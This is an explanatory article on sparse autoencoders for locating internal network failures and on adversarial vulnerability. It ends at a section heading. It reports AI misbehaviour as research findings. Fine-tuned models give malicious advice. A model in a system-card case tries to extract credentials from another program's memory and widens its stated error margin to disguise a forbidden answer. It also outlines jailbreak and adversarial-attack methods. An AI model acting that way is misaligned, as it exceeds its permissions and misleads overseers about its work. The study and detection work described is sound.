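# Sparse autoencoders as tools for finding internal failures in neural networks and diagnosing adversarial vulnerability

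## What do sparse autoencoders read, and what is an internal failure?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to see what the larger network represents. It converts the long list of numbers inside a layer into a small number of active units, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Korean text. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying how they work inside. Researchers use it to look for faults that tests of a model's outputs can miss. They have also begun to ask whether it can explain why slightly altered images or reworded prompts cause a network to make mistakes.

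### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new vector, called its activation, and passes that on. A language model produces one activation per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), and in a mid-sized model each activation has several thousand entries. Researchers usually call a single entry a neuron.

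Interpreting a layer by noting what each neuron responds to works for some neurons but fails for many, because many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron, in a small language model trained for the paper, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and knowing that one is active reveals very little about the input.

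Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from a different unit, the direction. On this view a network represents a property of the input, a feature, as a direction in the space of activations, and that direction usually runs across many neurons at once. Early evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". If several features are present, the activation h is their weighted sum:

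h = Σ aᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the unit-length direction of feature i, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and used one of them, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. They concede that this definition is slightly circular.

A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles, however, grows exponentially with n. A network that uses them can represent more features than it has dimensions, and this is superposition. The price is interference. Suppose a later layer measures feature j by taking the dot product of h with fⱼ:

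fⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ), summing over every i other than j

The first term is the feature's true strength. The remaining terms are interference, spurious contributions from other active features whose directions overlap with fⱼ. If features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, few are active together and the interference stays small.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in a network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented two of them, each in its own dimension, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring features in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. These were toy networks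 trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results generalise to real networks.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove that a layer uses superposition. Bricken and colleagues ruled out superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain why with an example of one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron responds to one feature and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it responds to two, so training favours the neuron that responds to two.

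### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions out of a large unknown set, the task is to recover the set and, for each input, the strengths. A sparse autoencoder attempts both at once. In the plain version that Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use, three lines define it:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

h′ = W_dec z

loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

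The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias b, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the result z is a latent. The decoder then builds a copy h′ of the activation by adding up the columns of W_dec, each of which is the direction for one latent and is weighted by that latent's value. The number of latents, called the dictionary size, exceeds the number of neurons, often many times over. The first term of the loss penalises a poor copy. The second term is the L1 norm of z, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which pushes most latents to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

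Many versions add a bias to the decoder and hold its columns at length 1. Without the length constraint, training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making z smaller and the columns longer. Training needs a large store of activations but no labels. The loss doesn't reward latents for being meaningful to people, so it is an empirical finding that many of them can be named. Papers often call latents "SAE features", but a latent may not match a feature that the network itself uses.

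A layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three latents is small enough to work by hand. In this example, the latents stand for "dog", with direction (1, 0), "wolf", with direction (0.28, 0.96), and "car", with direction (−0.8, −0.6), and the encoder and decoder use the same directions. A picture of a dog produces the activation h = (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2 for dog, 0.56 for wolf and −1.6 for car. ReLU sets the car latent to 0. The 0.56 for wolf is entirely interference. The picture contains no wolf, but the dog is present at strength 2, and the dog and wolf directions have a dot product of 0.28.

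With b = 0, the wolf latent therefore stays on and makes the reconstruction less accurate. Lowering every bias to −0.6 switches it off but also lowers the dog latent's activation by 0.6. If λ is 0.1, the total loss still falls from 0.57 to 0.50, so training leads to the sparser code even though it understates the dog latent's activation by 30%. This understatement is called shrinkage, and two later designs remove it.

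| Encoder | z (dog, wolf, car) | Copy h′ | Squared error | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, b = 0 | (2, 0.56, 0) | (2.16, 0.54) | 0.31 | 2 |
| ReLU, b = −0.6 | (1.4, 0, 0) | (1.4, 0) | 0.36 | 1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.6 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the L0 of the code, the number of latents active on an input. Researchers want to keep L0 small, but they use the L1 norm as a stand-in because gradient-based training can handle it.

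*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and zeroes the rest. This fixes L0 directly, so the loss needs only the squared error. But k is the same for every input, so with k = 1, a picture of a dog beside a car would lose one of the two. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged and values below it become zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. The loss penalises L0 itself. Because L0 changes in jumps, it provides no gradient for learning the thresholds, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an approximate one for values close to the threshold. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), developers cannot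 set the L0 of a JumpReLU autoencoder directly, and reaching a target takes extensive tuning.

Real dictionaries have far more than three latents. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million on GPT-4. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a typical recent release, provides about 64,000 latents for activations of 4,096 numbers, with at most 50 or 100 active per token. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google's GemmaScope 2 covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Many researchers therefore now start from autoencoders that somebody else trained. The settings still matter. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that a badly chosen L0 gives incorrect features, and without countermeasures Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of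 latents go "dead", meaning that they never activated.

The copy is also never perfect. In the small language model that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the reconstruction error, h − h′, accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the activations. A stricter test replaces h with h′ in the running model and checks how much worse its predictions become. The two measures can disagree. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that allowing more active latents barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the copies from their largest autoencoder, it predicted text only about as well as a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, which is a large loss. Any fault in the part of h that the copy misses will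 not show up in the latents.

Most of this work concerns language models, but the method also works on images. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) applied it to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They report that, on a benchmark built from human judgements, latents respond to one kind of thing much more consistently than the original neurons do.

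### How latents get their names

Training does not label the latents. To describe one, a researcher gathers the inputs that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used language models instead. They recorded each latent's activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they then showed Llama 3.1 70B forty short passages with the activating tokens marked and asked for a brief description. They scored each description by how well a language model, given only that description, could pick out which other passages activate the latent.

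They estimate that writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million latents. Labels based only on the passages that activate a latent most strongly tend to be too narrow, which is one of several reasons to treat a label as a hypothesis. The default labels on Neuronpedia, a public platform for browsing latents, come from the small model GPT-4o-mini, according to *SAEExplainer* (2026). Newer systems work more like an experimenter. For example, the system in *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes several explanations for a latent, tests them on new text and revises them.

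The linear probe, an older tool, starts with a named property and finds a direction for it. A researcher collects examples with and without the property, such as hostile and friendly messages, and trains a linear classifier on their activations to tell them apart. Like a latent, the probe takes a dot product with h, but its direction comes from the labels, so its meaning is known in advance to the extent that the labels are clean. A latent's direction comes from training for reconstruction and sparsity, and researchers have to work out its meaning afterwards.

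Supervised methods are suited to testing for known properties, because somebody must suspect a property before collecting examples of it. Marks and colleagues complain that these methods "demand that researchers begin with the answer". A dictionary of latents can reveal a property that nobody suspected, but it may lack a latent for the property that matters. Gao and colleagues checked for such gaps with 61 labelled yes/no tasks on subjects like sentiment and language, finding the single latent that best predicted the label in each. These latents predicted the labels better than the best single entries of the raw activation, but that is a weak comparison because an ordinary probe uses all the entries together.

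### Internal failure modes

An internal failure mode is a recurring pattern inside a network that causes a class of wrong or unsafe outputs. Each wrong output is a single event that anyone can observe from outside. For example, the Qwen Team describe a model that mixed Chinese into its reply to an English prompt. Ranking the latents by how strongly they were active on the reply identified one for Chinese-language text, and suppressing that latent while the model wrote removed the Chinese. The stray Chinese is the wrong output, and the latent's activity on an English prompt is a candidate for the internal failure. It becomes a failure mode if the same activity causes many such replies.

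The distinction matters because a model can have a failure mode even when all its outputs are correct. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender perfectly predicted profession in that data, so a classifier that relied on gender would have made no mistakes. On a balanced set with men and women in both professions, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. In the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession, it was right only 24.4% of the time. The classifier already relied on gender when training ended, but the errors appeared only when the data changed.

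In other cases, different kinds of errors share one internal source, which sorting the errors by topic would not reveal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as incorrect advice on car maintenance. The resulting model also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting bank robbery to a user who wanted money quickly. Among 2.1 million latents, they found one, which they named "toxic persona", that was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them.

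A failure can also be a lack of activation. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) reports that units that support refusal can stay inactive on a harmful request. This is the hardest of these failures to see, because roughly 99% of latents are inactive on any given prompt.

### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

The failures in the professions classifier and the Chinese reply occurred on ordinary inputs. Attackers instead look for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network give a wrong output, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the image classifier GoogLeNet's answer for a photograph by altering each pixel value by at most 0.007, too little for a person to notice.

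The perturbation budget defines how small a change to the input must be. An L-infinity budget of ε lets every pixel value move by up to ε. An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, moving every value by 0.01 takes an L-infinity budget of 0.01 and an L2 budget of 1. With the same L2 budget, an attacker could instead change a single pixel from black to white. A claim that a network is robust therefore means little unless it states the type and size of the budget.

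To find a harmful change cheaply, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

In this formula, x is the input, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's parameters. A one-step attack also exists for L2 budgets (*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, 2018).

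Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each step, it projects the input back into the allowed set, which under an L-infinity budget means clipping any pixel that has moved too far. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, and PGD became a standard test. As they acknowledge, PGD does not guarantee finding the worst input, because every run could miss an isolated point with higher loss.

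Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches the set S of allowed changes for the change δ that raises the loss most, a search that PGD carries out approximately. The outer part adjusts the network to do well even on inputs changed in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used FGSM for the inner step, and the error rate of their digit classifier on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Attacks succeeded more often on harder images. In 2017, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 46% of the images correctly under their strongest attack.

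Language models face a related threat called a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of the subject, defines this formally: an attacker transforms a harmful request into a new prompt and succeeds if the model's response fulfils the intent of the *original* request. The judge ignores the new prompt because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. This definition sets no limit ε on the size of the change, and a jailbreak can be many times longer than the original request. An explanation of why tiny changes to an image fool a classifier therefore doesn't necessarily apply to jailbreaks.

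## How is a network's failure traced to particular latents?

To trace a failure, researchers usually collect inputs on which the network fails and similar inputs on which it doesn't, then rank the latents by how closely each one tracks the failure. They work out what the top few respond to. A latent can be active on every failure without contributing to any of them, so they then change those latents inside the running network to see whether the failure changes too. Finally, they repeat the test on inputs not used in the search.

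### From failing inputs to a ranked list

Good controls differ from the failing inputs as little as possible, apart from the failure itself. If the failures are all long medical questions and the controls are short jokes, the top latents will concern medicine. To study how a model picks a verb, Marks and colleagues paired "The teacher" with "The teachers". Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, sampled a misbehaving model repeatedly and paired a bad answer with a good answer to the same prompt. This gave them 35 pairs for a model trained on inaccurate health information.

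The simplest ranking uses the difference in mean activation:

Δᵢ = (mean of zᵢ on failing inputs) − (mean of zᵢ on controls)

A second kind of ranking estimates each latent's effect on the output. The researcher chooses a number m that measures the failure, such as the log-probability of the wrong answer minus that of the right one, and asks how m would change if latent i had the value zᵢ′ instead of zᵢ. Rerunning the network once per latent would answer this exactly, but that is too expensive for a dictionary of two million. Attribution replaces the exact answer with a first-order approximation:

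effectᵢ ≈ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ) · ∂m/∂zᵢ, where ∂m/∂zᵢ = dᵢ · ∇ₕm

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction in the decoder, and ∇ₕm is the gradient of m with respect to the activation h. The value zᵢ′ comes from the matched control or, if there is none, is set to zero or the latent's average. A single backward pass gives the ∇ₕm needed to compute the estimates for every latent in the layer.

The two rankings can differ greatly. Suppose latent A has a value of 4 on the failing inputs and 0 on the controls, while latent B has values of 1 and 0. A ranks first by difference in activation. But if m rises by only 0.05 per unit of A and by 1.2 per unit of B, setting A to zero changes m by about −0.2 and setting B to zero changes it by about −1.2, so B ranks first by attribution. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also distinguish attribution from the gradient alone. A large gradient identifies a latent that *could* produce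 the behaviour, even if it is inactive, whereas a large attribution also requires the latent to be active.

The approximation assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between zᵢ and zᵢ′. It fails where the output has levelled off, because the local slope is close to zero even though a large change in the latent would change the output. Marks and colleagues found its estimates accurate for most latents but too low in the earliest layers, so they used a slower variant, integrated gradients, which combines the slopes at ten points between the two values.

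Researchers then inspect the highest-ranked latents. They look at the passages that activate each latent most strongly and the words that become more or less likely when its activation changes. They check both because a latent's inputs and its effects can suggest different labels for it.

### Why a difference in activation is only correlation

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example of the problem, in which a layer contains two numbers that are equal on every natural input and the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not affect the output. Natural inputs can't reveal this, however many are collected, because the two numbers never differ on them. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention pushes activations in a direction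 in which the observed inputs never vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

Guo and colleagues also show this in a real model, Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical score based on activations ranked 39 latents for this kind of task. Ablating the top latent barely changed the probability, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that latent had been suppressing the right answer. The gradient predicted both results closely. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, but the gradient also did better in the wider comparison. Across four models, among single-latent ablations that changed the output, gradient estimates got the direction right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear fit to the latent's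 activation. Part of that gap comes from the comparison's design. The fit uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is active only earlier in the prompt, and the scoring counts that prediction as wrong.

An ablation separates things that always occur together in the data. The researcher removes one latent's contribution and leaves everything else in place:

h_new = h − zᵢ dᵢ

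This formula keeps the reconstruction error. Replacing h with the autoencoder's imperfect copy would mix damage from the copy with the effect of removing the latent. Amplification, usually called steering, adds a multiple of the direction: h_new = h + α dᵢ. Ablation tests whether the latent's actual activity contributed to the failure on these inputs, while steering tests whether more of it can cause the failure. A large α can cause the failure even if the latent has little to do with failures that occur naturally. In Guo and colleagues' tests, gradient estimates stayed close to the real effect for small changes but became inaccurate for most latents at five times their highest observed activation.

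Neither result means much without a comparison, since pushing a network hard in any direction may change its output. The usual control repeats the intervention with randomly chosen latents. The source of those latents matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), only about 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example differed between the original and the altered input, so only those could receive a nonzero attribution. Ablating an inactive latent does nothing, so almost any selection would look impressive next to a random draw from the whole dictionary. The paper therefore draws its controls from latents that received a score on at least one training example. A stricter control, which replaces the entire dictionary with a random one, tests the autoencoder itself.

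Testing candidate latents on fresh inputs helps rule out those that separated failures from controls by chance. If 2.1 million latents each switched on or off by coin toss, the probability that any one of them would be on for ten failures and off for ten controls would be about one in a million, so about two would separate the groups perfectly by chance. Real latents are on far less than half the time, which makes perfect separation by chance rarer, but a search over millions of them will still find weaker chance differences.

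### A classifier that relied on gender

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier, built on the 70-million-parameter language model Pythia-70M, on biographies of male professors and female nurses. They chose this data so that the classifier would confuse gender with profession, which let them measure how much of that fault remained after repair. Their repair method, SHIFT, needs no labelled data beyond the original training set, so it doesn't require labels that distinguish gender from profession.

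The researchers first used attribution to find the 67 latents that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on its training data. Because they had no paired inputs, they estimated the effect of setting each latent to zero. They inspected all 67 with the help of passages from a large collection of unlabelled text, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They then ablated those 55.

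| Classifier | Profession correct (%) | Answer matches gender (%) | Worst group correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
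| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about 50% of the time on the balanced test set. Removing the 55 latents lowered the match rate from 87.4% to 54.0%. Retraining on the same biased data then raised accuracy on profession without bringing back the gender cue, and the retrained classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced labels from the start.

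The comparison with neurons is the strongest evidence that the latents helped. Marks and colleagues had to abandon a version of SHIFT based on human judgements of neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels, which SHIFT didn't have, to choose which neurons to remove, the classifier still relied heavily on gender. SHIFT's main weakness is its reliance on human judgement. Gender is a familiar signal, and the researchers had introduced it themselves. An unfamiliar cue, such as a quirk of how one hospital formats its records, would be much harder to pick out of 67 latents.

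### Personas behind broad misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, the broadly malicious behavior that GPT-4o shows after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad answers. They compared models instead of sets of inputs. They ran the same 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, then ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had risen, averaging over nine misaligned models.

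Wang and colleagues kept the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most and steered the original model with each in turn. They then adjusted the strength for each latent so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and identified the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, "toxic persona", had ranked tenth by increase in activation, and the others had ranked 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. The ranking was useful for discarding more than 99.9% of the dictionary, but it was a poor guide to which of the remaining latents mattered.

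Several of the ten latents respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic characters in fiction. "Toxic persona" responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and, in chat data, to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with their other habits. Steering with "toxic persona" made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm latents did produce factual errors.

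The "toxic persona" latent was also clearly more active before the misbehaviour was visible, when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. However, the researchers already knew which latent to watch, because they had found it in misaligned models. In a more realistic test, they ranked latents using the fine-tuning data alone, without prompts that elicit the misbehaviour. "Toxic persona" and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, though someone would have had to recognise their importance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the case was fairly easy in other ways too. The misbehaviour was known, simple to grade and caused by a short period of narrow training, so the relevant change was likely to stand out.

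The finding extends beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of fine-tuning amplified latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models. Steering single latents made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and returned misaligned models to near their normal rates of misbehaviour. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these latents and repeatedly found stories of villains and domination, which fits the idea that the characters come from the original training text. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* instead examined the latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning, which a search for increases alone would miss. Several related to a helpful assistant persona and were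 causally linked to good behaviour.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing later used attribution to study emergent misalignment again, partly because the earlier method needs two closely related models, one of which behaves well. They selected 100 latents by attribution and 100 by difference in activation, then steered with each of them. More of the latents chosen by attribution than by activation difference could increase or reduce the misbehaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same held for a second model, which sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs.

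One latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", topped the attribution list for both models. It responds to heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model's answers aggressive and inflammatory. Of all the latents they tested, it caused the largest increases in both misalignment (53%) and undesirable validation (40%). This suggests that two seemingly unrelated faults share an internal cause, at least partly.

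### Entities that a model does not recognise

Language models sometimes invent facts about people or things they know nothing about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

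They scored each latent by how often it was active on the last token of the name:

s_known = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

The score for unknown entities is the reverse. Ferrando and colleagues chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, because a latent that separates known films from unknown ones might only be responding to a certain style of film title. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random text. The best latents were in the middle layers. One responds to "Michael Jordan", and its counterpart for unknown entities responds to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

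Ferrando and colleagues ran the causal test on 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which the chat version of Gemma 2 2B already refused to answer. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100%, while adding the known-entity direction lowered them slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer when the researchers added the known-entity direction. For comparison, they added ten random latents at the same layer and strength. The added vector was about twice the length of the activation itself, so these results mainly show what the directions can do. Another test, more informative about normal behaviour, altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which shows that the model's ordinary refusals depend on that direction.

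They also traced part of the mechanism to certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. These heads retrieve facts about an entity from its name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to the name even when the entity was well known, which would make the facts harder to retrieve. The effects on refusal were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

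Ferrando and colleagues tested whether a latent could predict hallucinations that occur without steering. They excluded questions that a chat model refused to answer, then looked for a latent whose activation before the answer began differed between correct and wrong answers. The best one responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information. On held-out questions, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. This signal is useful but leaves many errors undetected.

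### A laboratory investigates its own model

Laboratories have since begun using these methods to check new models. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of the model sometimes broke rules to finish a task. In one session the model lacked the credentials to submit a code change and tried to extract them from another program's memory.

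Anthropic's staff had trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. During the search for credentials, latents for security risks and unsafe code were active. In another session, the model was told not to read certain database records, but a search it had written too broadly returned the answer to its task. No worrying latents were active while the model wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating became strongly active. Latents for avoiding suspicion then became active as the model widened its stated margin of error to make the answer look less exact. From the transcript alone, it would have been hard to tell whether the broad search was deliberate cheating. These readings are still correlations, and each depends on the latent's label.

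In the steering experiments, amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" latent strongly suppressed the search for credentials, although one might expect it to encourage the search. The model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. Subtracting the same direction also suppressed the search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic's explanation is that the latent represents both the risky act and its wrongness, so moderate amplification promotes the risky act and strong amplification triggers refusal. A researcher who tried only one direction and one strength would have reached the wrong conclusion about what this latent does.

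Anthropic had less success explaining why some bad behaviours, such as cheating on tasks, had become more common during the later stages of training. A latent's effect often changed during training, and the latents whose activation had shifted most were not clearly the ones with the largest effects. A plain text search of the training data sometimes worked better and found examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour. Ranking latents by their change in activation worked for Wang and colleagues after a short, narrow fine-tuning, but the Anthropic result suggests that it may not work nearly so well across a long and varied training process.

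### Locating a cue in an image

In an image classifier, naming a latent may not be enough to trace a failure, because a cue such as "green" could come from the object or from the grass behind it. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, use PatchSAE to record where in an image each latent is active. They applied it to a version of CLIP that divides each image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and computes a separate activation of 768 numbers for each patch. PatchSAE decomposes each patch's activation into 49,152 latents.

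To summarise a whole image, Lim and colleagues count the patches on which latent s exceeds a small threshold τ:

count(s) = Σⱼ 1[zₛ(patch j) > τ]

Adding these counts over all images of a class shows which latents are typical of that class. Weighting each image patch by a latent's value there locates the cue, leaving the relevant part of the image visible and darkening the rest. In two pictures of hens in different settings, the same "hen" latent highlighted the bird in both, while other latents highlighted yellow areas or netting in only one. Another latent responded to the printed word "MILK".

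When a classifier wrongly calls a bird a seabird, the map can show whether the active latents are on the bird or on the water around it, but not whether the classifier used them. Lim and colleagues tested that separately by replacing the layer's activations with reconstructions from selected latents, and found that the latents carry information CLIP uses to tell classes apart. A latent active on one patch may also partly reflect something elsewhere in the picture, because layers before the one PatchSAE reads have already mixed information between patches.

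Interventions have confirmed that some misleading visual cues have latents that can be changed to reduce a network's errors. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) improved accuracy by suppressing latents for water and land backgrounds in a bird-classification task and for blond hair in a gender-classification task. They also made CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on an image to change its classification. Most latents can't be used this way. In the deeper layers, changing a latent had a clear, concentrated effect on CLIP's output for only about 10–15% of them.

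*Med-SegLens* (2026) applied a similar method to networks that outline brain tumours in medical scans. For each of three patient groups, it took the 60 scans with the worst results and rescaled the most active latents by factors from 0.25 to 5. Amplifying them improved the outlines in 60–71% of these cases. Most of the helpful latents represented background, and strengthening them suppressed tumour responses where there was no tumour, so the networks' signal for healthy tissue may have been too weak. But choosing the most active latents on failed scans is a weaker method than comparing failed scans with matched successes, because it would also select latents that are highly active on every scan.

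## Why might overlapping features make a network vulnerable to small perturbations?

The failures traced so far occurred on unaltered inputs. Researchers don't agree on why adversarial examples, which are deliberately altered, cause networks to fail. One explanation, first tested in 2022, is that a network's features overlap, which is called superposition, so an attacker can change one feature a lot by changing many others slightly.

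### How small changes add up

Suppose an attacker changes the strength of each feature i by a small amount δᵢ. A later layer's reading of a target feature t, fₜ · h, then shifts by

Δ(fₜ · h) = δₜ + Σ δᵢ (fᵢ · fₜ), summing over every i other than t

The first term is the attacker's direct change to the target, and the rest is interference. If the directions were all at right angles, the interference would be zero and the attacker could only change the target directly. If they overlap, the attacker can match the sign of each δᵢ to the sign of its overlap, so every term pushes the reading the same way.

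Suppose a target feature overlaps with 100 other features by 0.1 each, so their directions are nearly perpendicular to the target's, at about 84 degrees. If the attacker raises all 101 features by e, the target's reading rises by e + 100 × 0.1e = 11e. Without overlap, it would rise by e.

This elevenfold gain assumes an L-infinity budget of e. With an L2 budget of e, the attacker has to divide the budget among the features. If the attacker divides it evenly among all 101, each can move by only about 0.1e, and almost all of the advantage disappears. The best division moves each feature in proportion to its effect on the reading. The target then moves by 0.71e and each of the others by 0.071e, which raises the reading by √2 e.

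| What the attacker moves | Shift, L-infinity budget e | Shift, L2 budget e |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | e | e |
| All 101 features equally | 11e | 1.09e |
| Best choice | 11e | 1.41e |

If gᵢ is the overlap between feature i and the target, the largest possible shift is e(1 + Σ|gᵢ|) under an L-infinity budget of e and e√(1 + Σgᵢ²) under an L2 budget of e. Many tiny overlaps can therefore increase the shift much more under an L-infinity budget than under an L2 budget.

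A real attacker changes pixels, and limiting those changes doesn't limit feature changes in the same way. The size of the pixel change needed to move many features at once depends on all the layers in between. The overlaps determine how much damage a given set of feature changes does, but we can't tell from them how easily an attacker can produce those changes.

### Why ordinary inputs rarely cause trouble

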